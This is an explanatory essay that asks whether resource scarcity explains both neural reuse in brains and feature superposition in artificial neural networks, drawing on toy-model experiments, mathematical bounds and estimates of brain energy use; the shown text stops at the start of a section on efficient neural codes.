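# Scarce resources as an explanation of neural reuse in brains and superposition in artificial networks

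## What are neural reuse and superposition?

Neural reuse is the use of one brain circuit or region for several tasks, often without loss of its original function. In superposition, an artificial neural network stores features (properties of the input that it represents) along overlapping directions from which later stages can still read them back. A layer typically stores more features this way than it has dimensions. In both cases, one component serves several functions or features. Neural reuse is a topic in neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, while superposition belongs to interpretability research, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs.

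Writers in both fields have offered much the same explanation. Components are scarce or use a lot of resources, so a system that shares them among functions does better than one that gives each function its own. If that is right, one principle of economy explains both neural reuse in brains and superposition in artificial networks.

### Neurons, units and features

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other neurons and, when those signals are strong enough, sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike. A brain region is a patch of tissue that anatomists or experimenters have marked off. In the human cortex (the folded outer sheet of the brain), a region usually contains millions of neurons. Much of the human evidence on reuse concerns regions because it comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen near active neurons and cannot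 distinguish single cells.

Artificial networks are made of units, which researchers often call neurons. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and usually applies a simple function to the sum. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The unit's output is its activation. Units form layers, each feeding the next, and the number of units in a layer is its width.

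The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, which can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis, or dimension, per unit. A layer of two units gives a plane. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in this space. If the feature is "written in French", then the more strongly the network registers French, the further the point moves in the French direction, which need not line up with the axis of any single unit. The term "feature" is still loosely defined. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), the paper that most current work on superposition builds on, considers three provisional definitions without settling on one.

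Two features can share one unit. Suppose the unit's activation is 1 when a text is in French and −1 when a text mentions a dog. A later stage can detect French by looking for a positive number and dogs by looking for a negative one, and both readings are correct as long as no text has both properties. A French text about a dog gives 1 − 1 = 0, which is also the activation for an English text about tax law, so both readings fail. This is an example of cross-talk, which is error in reading one feature caused by another feature stored along an overlapping direction. If French texts and mentions of dogs are both uncommon and unrelated to each other, such failures are even rarer than either feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the same arrangement with two abstract features.

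### Neural reuse

The best-known general account of neural reuse is by the cognitive scientist Michael Anderson, who argues in *Neural reuse* (2010) that circuits that evolved or developed for one purpose commonly acquire others. This can happen without injury, loss of the old function or much local rewiring. His own version, the massive redeployment hypothesis, starts from the premise that evolution will often favour using existing components for new tasks over developing new circuits.

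The hypothesis depends on distinguishing a circuit's working, the low-level operation it performs, from its uses, the tasks that operation serves. Penner-Wilger and Anderson (2013), in *The relation between finger gnosis and mathematical ability*, compare a circuit to a software component that sorts lists. Programs with quite different purposes can include the component, but it only sorts in each of them. Their biological example is finger sense, the ability to tell which of one's hidden fingers someone has touched. Children who are good at this tend to be good at arithmetic. They propose that one circuit serves both abilities and suggest that its working resembles an ordered row of storage slots, each of which can point to something else. In adults, magnetic stimulation over one site in the left parietal lobe disrupted both finger sense and number comparison. This result fits their proposal,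 but they acknowledge that it also fits the older view that children link numbers to fingers by counting on them.

The main evidence for massive redeployment is Anderson's survey of 1,469 fMRI experiments in eleven task domains, including vision, language, memory and emotion. He found that a typical cortical region was active in nine of the domains. That figure depends heavily on region size, and he got it by dividing the cortex into 66 large areas. When he used a much finer division, the 968 small regions that were active at all were active in an average of 4.32 domains, though 92 per cent of them were still active in at least two.

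Finer measurement can also split an apparently shared region into parts. Broca's area, in the left frontal lobe, is a standard example of a language region that is also active in many other tasks. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, analysed each subject's brain separately instead of averaging across subjects. They found one part that responded to sentences and little else, surrounded by parts that were more active during the difficult version of all seven tasks they tried. Wolna, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *The Extended Language Network*, explain that averaging hides such boundaries because functional areas sit in slightly different places in different people, so an average blurs neighbouring areas together. In their data from 772 people, the areas selective for language fill less than 5 per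 cent of the brain's grey matter. Anderson's count is therefore good evidence that large regions serve many domains, but weaker evidence that any given circuit does. Some sharing clearly remains at this finer scale, however, since the general-purpose parts of Broca's area each have many uses.

It is less clear that scarcity is the reason for the reuse. Ptak, Doganci and Bourgeois (2021), in *From Action to Cognition*, take Anderson to argue that the brain reuses circuits because it already consumes a lot of energy, and reusing a circuit takes less than growing another. Anderson does say that total neural mass should stay small and that reuse helps keep it small. But he also describes evolution as a search through parts of unknown function for a few that happen to do something useful. On that description, an old circuit gains a new use because it was already there and worked well enough, which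 could happen even if new circuits took few resources to grow.

Anderson's prediction that older brain regions should have more uses, because they have been available for longer, fits the search account at least as well as the economic one. Regions farther forward in the brain do tend to be active in fewer domains, but the correlation is modest (−0.31). It also supports the prediction only if the back of the brain is older than the front, an assumption Anderson himself calls an oversimplification.

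### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Many units in artificial networks seem to respond to several unrelated features, which makes interpretability researchers' work much harder. Such units are called polysemantic neurons. A forum post, *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, gives the example of units in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice. It also cites an attempt to have GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, an earlier language model. The explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 per cent. Polysemanticity may not account for all the rest, since some may have had no describable pattern, or one that GPT-4 missed.

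Superposition is one possible cause. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of a layer of two units that has to represent three colours. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, so at least two of the colour directions must overlap. Spaces with many dimensions, however, contain a great many directions that are almost at right angles to one another. Elhage and colleagues' superposition hypothesis is that trained networks use these directions to represent more features, with a little cross-talk between them. They showed that very small networks trained on artificial data do this.

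Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition with two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single decoder (a procedure for reading features back out of the activations) must recover every feature to a stated accuracy. The second condition excludes overlap that loses the information needed to recover the features.

The definition of superposition concerns the directions of features rather than the responses of units, and an example from the same survey shows why. Suppose a network has two units and two features, with feature A along the axis of unit 1 and feature B along the axis of unit 2. Each unit then responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, feature A adds about 0.71 to each unit, while feature B adds 0.71 to unit 2 and subtracts 0.71 from unit 1. Both units now respond to both features,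 which makes them polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and rotating back recovers each of them exactly. The features are not in superposition, and dimensions are not scarce, because there is one for each feature. When features outnumber dimensions, no rotation can give each feature its own axis.

Counting polysemantic neurons therefore does not measure superposition, let alone scarcity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, adds that the usual tools for extracting features can return plausible features even without superposition. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much of a trained model's polysemanticity comes from superposition and how much from other causes, such as rotation.

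Neural reuse and superposition also differ in what the shared part does. In Anderson's account, a circuit performs the same operation in every use, as the sorting routine does. In superposition, the same activation can be evidence of French on one input and of something unrelated on the next, and later stages have to distinguish the two. A polysemantic neuron more closely resembles a nerve cell with mixed selectivity, which responds to combinations of task variables. But Shi and colleagues warn against treating every neuron with several responses as the same phenomenon, because theories of mixed selectivity make different assumptions about the inputs and about how other cells read the activity.

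### What can be scarce

"Scarce" has no clear meaning until one names the resource. At least five are relevant, and they do not always come together.

The simplest scarce resource is the number of units. An engineer fixes an artificial network's width before training starts, which sets a hard limit for that network. A brain has no such setting, but each neuron takes up space and needs upkeep even when it is silent.

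Neural activity also uses energy. The human brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses 20 per cent of its calories (*Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, 2024), and part of that energy goes to sending and receiving spikes. An ordinary artificial network, by contrast, evaluates every unit on every input, so a unit with an activation of zero takes as much arithmetic as any other. Exceptions include mixture-of-experts networks, which run only some blocks of units on each input.

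A brain's wiring uses material, space, energy and time, and longer connections use more. Anderson's hypothesis has to allow for this because reused parts may be far apart. Connections in an artificial network have no length mathematically, although moving numbers around a chip still takes time and energy.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, mainly its weights. The rough equivalent in the brain is the strengths of synapses, the junctions between neurons. Using fewer units does not necessarily mean using fewer parameters. Shi and colleagues point out that a simple linear readout needs one weight for every pairing of a feature with a unit. Reading 10,000 features from a layer of 1,000 units therefore takes ten million weights.

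Precision, finally, is how finely a system can distinguish levels of activity. If activations run from −1 to 1 and later stages can distinguish only steps of 0.5, each unit has five usable values and ten units have 5<sup>10</sup> combinations, a little under ten million. Rearranging feature directions cannot raise that limit. In brains, greater precision appears to require more energy. *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity* (Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues, 2022) found that food-restricted mice used 29 per cent less energy at synapses in the visual cortex, while the cells' tuning to the orientation of lines became 32 per cent broader. Those mice were male, and the 2024 follow-up found that the effect differs between the sexes.

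### One kind of pressure, two systems

"Common cause" here means the same kind of pressure acting on two unconnected systems. For example, Hong Kong and Manhattan both built upwards because land was expensive, and no event in one city explains the towers in the other. In philosophy the term usually means a single event with two effects, such as a power cut that darkens two houses, but nobody proposes such an event for brains and networks. Engineers did borrow the idea of the unit from the neuron, but superposition emerges in training rather than being copied from the brain.

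Put this way, the explanation consists of three claims, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

1. Scarcity produces sharing in each system. If components become scarcer or more expensive while everything else stays the same, sharing should increase. Sharing among plentiful parts would show that scarcity is not the only route to it.

2. The same conditions predict when sharing occurs. Brains and networks might both share under pressure and still follow different rules about which functions go together. A common principle should pick out the same circumstances in both, for example that two functions are rarely needed at the same moment.

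3. The various costs push in the same direction. A network of fixed width saves units by sharing them, and may pay for little else. A brain pays for cells, spikes and wiring at once, and an arrangement that saves cells could lengthen the connections between them or keep the remaining cells busier.

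## Why do networks store more features than they have dimensions?

Scarcity is easier to study in an artificial network than in a brain, because an experimenter can set the network's width, the number of features and how often each one occurs, then train the network and examine the result. Elhage and colleagues did this with a toy model, a network small enough to inspect weight by weight, which they trained on synthetic data whose features they knew.

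### The toy model

The network receives a list of numbers, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, one for each feature. Each feature is active with probability p. If it is active, its number is a random value between 0 and 1, and otherwise its number is 0. The network has to pass the list through a layer with fewer units than features, and then rebuild the list from that layer's activations.

The first step is linear. Each feature i has a direction w<sub>i</sub>, and the layer's activations h are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature:

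h = Σ<sub>i</sub> x<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub>

To read feature i back, the network measures how far h extends along w<sub>i</sub> (the dot product w<sub>i</sub> · h), adds an adjustable constant b<sub>i</sub>, called a bias, and applies a ReLU:

x′<sub>i</sub> = ReLU(w<sub>i</sub> · h + b<sub>i</sub>)

The same directions serve for storing and for reading. Training adjusts the directions and biases to make the average of this loss as small as possible:

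L = Σ<sub>i</sub> I<sub>i</sub> (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>)²

The importance I<sub>i</sub> sets how much an error on feature i counts. For example, floppy ears would have high importance in a network that tells dog breeds apart.

The toy model's loss doesn't penalize activity, connections or parameters, so width is the only scarce resource. The model can therefore test whether scarce dimensions alone lead features to share them. It doesn't cover cases such as networks whose inactive units use no resources, where Elhage and colleagues doubt that sharing would help.

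"Toy Models of Superposition" opens with a demonstration that has five features of differing importance and a layer of two units. When every feature is always active, training gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is active with probability 0.2, training arranges four features in two pairs, with the directions in each pair pointing exactly opposite ways, and drops only the least important feature. At a probability of 0.1, all five features have directions, which point to the corners of a pentagon.

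In all three cases, the layer has two units and the data has five features, so dimensions are equally scarce. This scarcity causes the network to drop features when they are common and to have them share dimensions only when they are rare.

The ReLU makes sharing workable. Suppose that one feature in the pentagon is active with value 1, every direction has length 1 and the biases are zero. The active feature's reading is 1. The two neighbouring directions, 72 degrees away, give readings of 0.31, and the two on the far side, 144 degrees away, give −0.81. These four features are absent, so their readings should be 0. The ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0 and leaves the two positive ones as cross-talk. A negative bias reduces this cross-talk but also lowers the active feature's reading, and training compensates by making the directions slightly longer.

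Elhage and colleagues also trained a version without the final ReLU. It never used superposition. However rare the features were, it kept the most important ones, one per dimension, and dropped the rest. For a linear network of this kind the loss is roughly

Σ<sub>i</sub> I<sub>i</sub> (1 − |w<sub>i</sub>|²)² + Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> I<sub>j</sub> (w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>)²

The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of length 1. The second grows whenever two directions overlap, and because the overlap is squared, negative overlap increases it as much as positive overlap. Storing an extra feature then never reduces the first sum enough to offset the increase in the second. With a ReLU, however, negative overlap does no harm as long as only one feature is active.

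### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues analyze the unit from the earlier example, shared by "written in French" and "mentions a dog", which is simple enough for an exact calculation. Let f<sub>1</sub> be 1 if the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let f<sub>2</sub> be 1 if it mentions a dog and 0 otherwise. Each is 1 with probability p, independently of the other. The unit's activation is h = f<sub>1</sub> − f<sub>2</sub>, and the decoder estimates f<sub>1</sub> as ReLU(h) and f<sub>2</sub> as ReLU(−h).

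As before, the decoder fails only on a French text about a dog, where h is 0 and the decoder reads both features as absent. Each feature then adds a squared error of 1, and such texts have probability p × p, so the expected squared error is 2p².

The alternative is to use the unit only for French and always read dogs as absent. This is wrong whenever a dog appears, so the expected error is p. Sharing is better when 2p² < p, which simplifies to p < 1/2.

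| Probability p | Sharing: 2p² | Dropping one feature: p | Dropping one, but guessing its average: p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

A dropped feature causes an error every time it occurs, while two features that share a unit cause errors only when they occur together. As features become rarer, the chance of both occurring together falls much faster than the chance of either one occurring. Sharing a unit therefore causes one fifth as much error as dropping a feature when each feature occurs with probability p = 0.1, and one fiftieth as much when p = 0.01.

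The last column of the table reflects a caveat from Shi and colleagues. A network that drops the dog feature can reduce its error by always outputting the feature's average value, p, instead of 0. Its error is then p(1 − p), and sharing has a lower error only when p is below 1/3. But the shared unit's decoder can make a similar adjustment by outputting, when h is 0, the probability that both features are present given that h is 0. With both adjustments, sharing again has the lower error whenever p is below 1/2. The exact threshold depends on details like these, but sharing is still better when features are rare.

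The same example shows why the linear network fails: a linear decoder gains nothing when two features share h. The best linear reading of h accounts for exactly half of each feature's variance, whatever the value of p. The total error is therefore p(1 − p), the same as recovering one feature perfectly and guessing the average of the other.

The calculation can also include differences in importance. If errors on French count 1 and errors on dogs count I, where I is less than 1, sharing has an expected error of p²(1 + I), and dropping dogs has an expected error of pI. Sharing has the lower error when p < I/(1 + I). For two equally important features that threshold is 1/2 again, but a feature one tenth as important is worth including only when p is below about 0.09. These calculations assume that the two features are independent. If French texts were mostly about dogs, the features would collide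 with a probability much higher than p².

### Sudden changes

The error of each arrangement follows a different curve, so the best arrangement switches abruptly where two curves cross. Elhage and colleagues looked for such switches by training networks with two features and one unit. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the frequency of both features from always active to active on one input in a hundred. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The settings fell into regions where the second feature was dropped, shared the unit or took it over, with sharp boundaries between them. Elhage and colleagues call these switches phase changes, by analogy with water freezing.

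In a second experiment, five equally important features, each active on 5 per cent of inputs, formed a regular pentagon in a two-unit layer. When the experimenters made one feature rarer, the others gradually moved closer to it and the pentagon stretched. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best solution changed abruptly to two antipodal pairs, which left out the rare feature. Rarity therefore makes it easier for features to share dimensions, but a feature that is much rarer than the others contributes too little to be stored.

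Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently replicated the basic results in comments published with the paper. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood also reported that the map of phases looks quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind also solved the case of two features and one unit exactly, without biases, and found another solution when both features are common and important, in which their directions point the same way and the unit registers a blend of the two. This does not count as superposition because the individual features cannot be recovered from the blend.

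The toy model's predictions are harder to test in real networks, because nobody can set the frequency of features in natural data. Elhage and colleagues point to InceptionV1, an image classifier in which the proportion of polysemantic neurons rises from early layers to late ones. Late layers detect more specific features, such as floppy ears instead of edges. These are presumably rarer, so the model predicts more sharing of neurons in late layers. The pattern fits, but they did not measure how rare the features were, and early and late layers differ in other ways.

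### Dividing up a fixed width

The share of a dimension that each feature receives can be calculated from the directions. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

C<sub>i</sub> = |w<sub>i</sub>|⁴ / Σ<sub>j</sub> (w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>)²

Elhage and colleagues call this quantity "dimensionality". The sum in the denominator includes feature i itself, which contributes |w<sub>i</sub>|⁴. If no other direction overlaps with w<sub>i</sub>, the fraction is 1 and the feature has a whole dimension. In an antipodal pair of unit vectors, it is 1/(1 + 1), or one half. In the regular pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2(0.31)² + 2(0.81)², or about 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 0.4 and the five capacities add up to 2, the width of the layer.

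The capacities can add up to at most the layer's width. Another result from Scherlis and colleagues helps explain why. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, C<sub>i</sub> is the fraction of feature i's variance that a linear reading along w<sub>i</sub> accounts for. A layer of m units supplies m numbers, and linear readings of them can account for at most m features' worth of variance in total. Superposition therefore divides the existing dimensions into smaller shares without adding new ones.

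The share of a dimension that each feature gets tends to take particular values. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied how rare the features were. Over a wide range of frequencies, the average feature had half a dimension, because the features had formed antipodal pairs (two features pointing in opposite directions). At other frequencies, the shares clustered at 3/4 (the corners of a tetrahedron), 2/3 (a triangle), 2/5 (a pentagon) and 3/8 (a twisted cube called a square antiprism). Elhage and colleagues suspect that this geometry is at least partly specific to the toy model.

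A feature with a capacity below one can still be recovered accurately. Each feature on the French-and-dog unit has a capacity of one half at every value of p, but the ReLU decoder recovers 89 per cent of its variance at p = 0.1 and 99 per cent at p = 0.01. Sharing can still do harm when the average error is low. Elhage and colleagues found that networks became more than three times as vulnerable to small changes in their inputs, chosen to do the most damage, once superposition had formed. This is because small changes to many overlapping features add up to a large error in one.

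Because the total is fixed, extra capacity for one feature has to come from another. Scherlis and colleagues analyze the allocation using each feature's marginal gain, which is how much the loss would fall if that feature received slightly more capacity. If two features share a dimension and one has a larger marginal gain, moving a little capacity to it lowers the loss. At the optimum, all features that hold a fraction of a dimension must therefore have equal marginal gains. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal gain is still above that common level when it can take no more, and it gets no capacity if its marginal gain is below that level even when it has none.

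This argument assumes only that extra capacity never makes the loss worse and that each permitted division of capacity can be achieved by some set of directions. It leaves open whether any features will share dimensions. If each addition to a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the one before, it makes sense to spread capacity over several features. If each addition reduces the loss by more, all the available capacity should go to whichever feature is ahead, and at the optimum each feature gets either a whole dimension or none.

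To find out which case applies when, Scherlis and colleagues solved a model of their own. The network has to output a single number, the sum of the squares of its input features, each weighted by an importance v<sub>i</sub>. Its units square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and there are fewer units than features. The features are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero and variance one. Under these assumptions the expected loss is

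(k − 1) Σ<sub>i</sub> (|w<sub>i</sub>|² − v<sub>i</sub>)² + 2 Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> (w<sub>i</sub> · w<sub>j</sub>)²

k is the kurtosis of the features, their average fourth power divided by the square of their variance. It is high when most of the variance comes from occasional large values. The first sum is the error in representing the features themselves. The second is the error from products of two different features. These products are not part of the true answer, and they are zero unless both features are active. When kurtosis is high, the first error counts more relative to the second, so the network does better to represent more features and accept more overlap between them.

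The threshold is a kurtosis of 3, which is also the kurtosis of the bell curve. At 3 or below, features don't share dimensions, and the most important ones get a whole dimension each. Above 3, features whose importance is above a cut-off still get their own dimension, those below 2/(k − 1) times the cut-off, where k is the kurtosis, get no dimension at all, and those in between share. The cut-off is lower in a wider layer, because there are enough dimensions to give less important features their own.

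Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is non-zero with probability p, and its non-zero values are spread evenly over a range centred on zero, its kurtosis is 9/(5p), which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1 the kurtosis is 18, and features share dimensions if their importance is between 12 per cent and 100 per cent of the cut-off. At p = 0.01 the kurtosis is 180, and the range starts at about 1 per cent. But a feature that is never quite zero could also have a kurtosis above 3 if it occasionally took very large values. In this model, sharing is favoured when a feature matters much more on some inputs than on others, and sparsity is one way to meet that condition.

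The figure of 3 is specific to this model, but the broader pattern is more robust. Scherlis and colleagues tested both their own network and the Elhage network with squaring units, ReLUs and a smoothed version of the ReLU. In their own network, all three produced abrupt, all-or-nothing allocation for common features and a region of sharing for rare ones. In the Elhage network, by contrast, features often stuck near half a dimension instead of taking intermediate values, and with six features in three dimensions, a feature sometimes shared dimensions even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others.

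### How many features fit

The number of almost perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with its width. If only a fixed number of features is active at once, a layer can store d′ yes-or-no features with a width of order log d′. For a million features, the base-2 logarithm is about 20. The required width is larger than this by a constant factor, which depends on how many features are active together and how much error is acceptable, but still far below a million.

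The network has to recover features from sums of their directions, so keeping the directions well separated is not enough. In the three-colour example from *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, red, green and blue are placed 120 degrees apart in the plane. A colour's position identifies it as long as it contains at most two of the three. If all three are allowed, a dark red lands on the same point as a pale salmon, and no decoder can tell them apart.

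The same paper proves how many features can be active at once in the Elhage network before it misidentifies them. If the active features are a random selection, the number can be of order m/log d, where m is the number of units and d is the total number of features. If the network has to handle every possible combination, the number falls to order √m, even when the feature directions are spread as well as possible. For a layer of 10,000 units and a million features, that means roughly 720 active features in the first case and 100 in the second, ignoring constant factors. A network that only has to do well on typical inputs can therefore pack its features much more densely than one that has to work on every input.

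This also limits the exponential figure. In the toy model each feature is active with a fixed probability p, so adding features raises the number active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues use a bound from compressed sensing (the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements) to show that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the width. It could grow exponentially only if the existing features became rarer with each one added. The bound is higher for rarer features, at about 22 features per dimension when p = 0.01 and about 145 when p = 0.001, again up to a constant.

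### Computing with shared units

So far the network has only had to reproduce its input. Real layers compute new features from old ones, and Elhage and colleagues tested a simple case of this by training networks to output the absolute value of each feature, which could now be negative. A ReLU network can do this exactly with two units per feature, one that responds to positive values and one that responds to negative values. The networks had 100 features of steadily decreasing importance and 40 units, enough for 20 features without sharing units.

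Every unit served one feature when the features were always active, and also at p = 0.3. At p = 0.1, a few units mixed features slightly. At p = 0.03, a few units each handled many unimportant features, while the important features kept their own units. By p = 0.001, every unit was highly polysemantic.

One pair of units shows how the sharing worked. The first unit responds strongly to feature A (a weight of 2) and weakly, in the opposite direction, to feature B (−1/2). The output for A multiplies the unit's activation by 1/2, and the output for B multiplies it by 2. When B drives the unit, A's output therefore receives only a small error, but when A drives it, B's output receives a large positive one. A second unit cancels this error by pushing B's output below zero, and the final ReLU sets the negative result to zero.

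The experiment shows that training can find shared computation, but it does not measure how much sharing helps. Elhage and colleagues chose the numbers to make the effect easy to see. They note that changing p changes the task, so losses at different values of p are not comparable. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that the computation in this model and in Scherlis and colleagues' model is largely trivial. Researchers also dispute whether some later, apparently stronger examples involve shared computation.

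*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) addresses the question with proofs. The main task it studies is computing a list of d′ ANDs. An AND is a new yes-or-no feature that is present when two given features are both present. For example, "French text about a dog" combines "French text" and "text about a dog". The same network design must be able to compute any such list, in any order, with only its parameters changed.

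Their lower bound starts from a counting argument. A million outputs can be arranged in 1,000,000! different orders (the product of all whole numbers up to a million). Each order is a different task that needs different parameter settings, and distinguishing that many settings takes about 18.5 million bits. In general, the number of bits is of order d′ log d′. A square layer of m units has m² weights, so if each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the number of layers is fixed, the width must be at least of order √(d′ log d′). With a single layer and eight bits per weight, a million ANDs would need at least about 1,500 units. This is far below the million needed with one unit per AND, so the bound leaves plenty of room for ANDs to share units. Storing the answers needs a width of only order log d′, which is exponentially smaller than the width needed to compute them.

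Adler and Shavit prove that a bound of the same order holds even when the network may be wrong on any fixed fraction of the relevant inputs below one half. They also construct a network whose width, of order √d′ · log d′, is close to this bound. Their basic technique gives each AND its own random set of units, which overlaps a little with the sets of other ANDs. The AND's two inputs feed into that set, and its units respond only when both inputs are active. A clean-up step then removes the cross-talk, so errors do not build up from layer to layer.

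The lower bound applies to a design that can be set to perform any task in the family. A network built for one particular task can be smaller. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network that computes the ANDs of all pairs of d inputs, about d²/2 outputs, with a width of order √d multiplied by powers of log d. Each unit connects to a random subset of the inputs and responds when at least two of them are active. Averaging the units connected to both inputs in a pair shows whether that pair is present. For large d, the network's width is well below what Adler and Shavit's formula gives for the same number of outputs. The lower bound does not apply to this network because the list of pairs never changes, so the parameters need not specify which outputs to compute.

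Neither result is very informative about networks of practical size. The widths are orders of growth, and the logarithmic factors can be enormous. For a simpler version of the all-pairs network, in which each input has its own line into the layer, Shi and colleagues note that the factor is the eighth power of log d, about 25 billion for a million inputs. Adler and Shavit list further limits of their result. It covers yes-or-no features but not graded ones, the size of their construction grows exponentially with the number of features active at once, and their lower bound is weaker if the order of the outputs does not matter. The proofs also concern which weights exist, and training might not find them, although Adler and Shavit report that later work found their basic technique in small networks trained in the ordinary way.

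The lower bound applies to the number of parameters, and it limits the number of units only because a layer's width determines how many weights it has. Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) find a similar dependence for tasks of any kind in *Circuits in Superposition*. They show how to compress many small networks into one large network, provided that only a few of them have to run on any given input. The number of small networks that fit is roughly proportional to the number of weights in the large one. The scarce resource is therefore width for storage and mainly parameters for computation. Sharing units does not reduce the number of parameters needed to specify what the network should compute.

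## Does the brain's energy budget favour sharing neurons?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2006 that if saving energy were the main pressure on the brain's design, a brain would do best with as few systems as possible. But he thought a brain could evolve many functions only if evolution could modify the systems behind them separately, which requires many systems. He therefore expected the brain to have many systems that share parts wherever sharing doesn't make processing too inefficient, and he cited the massive redeployment hypothesis as evidence of such sharing.

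Anderson, who proposed the hypothesis, welcomed the support but rejected the argument. He replied that energy limits should lead to compact systems, with their parts close together, but not necessarily to fewer systems. He also suspected that the argument was inconsistent, because evolution can't freely modify two systems separately if they share parts. Carruthers had compared the mind to a hi-fi, whose owner can replace the tape deck and keep the speakers. Anderson suggests that the brain is more like a boom-box, in which the radio and tape player share knobs, transistors and chips, so a new chip for the radio might also change how tapes sound.

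Yet Anderson also credits reuse with keeping total neural mass small. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003) explain in *Communication in Neuronal Networks* that a smaller brain is usually an advantage because it takes less material and energy to build and maintain, less energy to carry, and lighter bones and muscles to support. Anderson therefore accepts an economic argument for reuse based on the amount of tissue, but not one based on the number of systems. These positions are compatible because if ten functions use the same million neurons, the brain still has ten systems but maintains one million neurons instead of ten million.

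How much energy a brain saves by sharing neurons depends on how much an idle neuron uses. If neurons used energy only when they fired, a brain could keep a separate set for every function without using more energy.

### What an idle neuron costs

A neuron uses some energy all the time and more when it fires. Even a silent neuron pumps ions (electrically charged atoms) across its membrane to maintain its resting potential, the voltage from which it can fire. Like any cell, it also replaces its proteins and fats, which researchers call housekeeping. When the neuron fires, ions flow into its output fibre and, at the synapses, into the neurons that receive the signal. Pumps then have to push those ions out again. Researchers measure all this energy use in molecules of ATP, the chemical that carries energy inside cells.

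In *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, Attwell and Laughlin (2001) calculated how much energy signalling uses in rodents from the number of ions that cross the membrane at each step. They estimated that one spike, including its effects on other neurons, uses about 710 million molecules of ATP. Keeping a neuron and its share of supporting cells at rest uses about 440 million molecules a second. At the average rate they assumed, four spikes a second, activity accounted for 87 per cent of the energy used for signalling and maintaining the resting state for the other 13 per cent.

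Their estimate of the energy a spike uses was too high because they had assumed, based on squid, that a spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium. Later recordings from mammalian cortex showed only 1.24 times the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) redid the budget with the lower figure in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. In the revised budget, activity used four times as much energy as resting potentials, down from 6.4 times.

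*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) estimates the firing rate that the human cortex's energy supply can support, rather than assuming a rate. Lennie started from the cortex's measured glucose use and subtracted the energy it uses whether or not neurons fire. Human neurons have longer fibres and more synapses than rat neurons, so he estimated that each human spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times the rat figure. About half of the cortex's energy goes to pumping ions, and resting potentials use about three quarters of that half. The remainder is enough for 0.16 spikes per neuron per second, or about one every six seconds.

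| Share of the cortex's energy | Rat, assuming 4 spikes a second (Howarth and colleagues) | Human, inferring 0.16 spikes a second (Lennie) |
|---|---|---|
| Housekeeping | 25% | about 48% |
| Resting potentials | 15% | 38% |
| Spikes and synapses | 60% | about 14% |

Fixed energy use therefore makes up 40 per cent of the rat budget and about 86 per cent of the human one. Part of this gap may come from the methods. Howarth and colleagues assumed that housekeeping takes a quarter of the total, and other estimates run up to half. Lennie's figure for spikes is a small difference between two large numbers, so if resting potentials used 10 per cent less energy than he thought, a third more would be left for spikes. When he chose extreme values that all reduced the energy per spike or increased the energy available, the average rate rose to 0.94 spikes a second. The sodium correction matters less.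 It lowers the energy used by his human spike by about a quarter, which raises the average rate to about 0.2 spikes a second.

An average this low means that very few neurons can be strongly active at once. Lennie counted ten spikes in 200 milliseconds as a strong signal. His best estimate was that the human cortex has enough energy for only one neuron in 312 to signal this strongly, even if all the others are silent. The brain's total energy use hardly changes with mental effort, so he concluded that the brain has to shift energy to the regions a task needs. The visual cortex, for example, uses about 50 per cent more glucose when a person looks at a rich, flickering pattern than in darkness. He estimated that this would allow between one in 63 and one in 25 of its neurons to signal strongly.

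### The most efficient level of activity

Low activity could be a constraint imposed by the energy supply or an efficient way to use neurons. Levy and Baxter's *Energy Efficient Neural Codes* (1996) began the theoretical study of this question by comparing the representational capacity of a population of neurons with its energy use.

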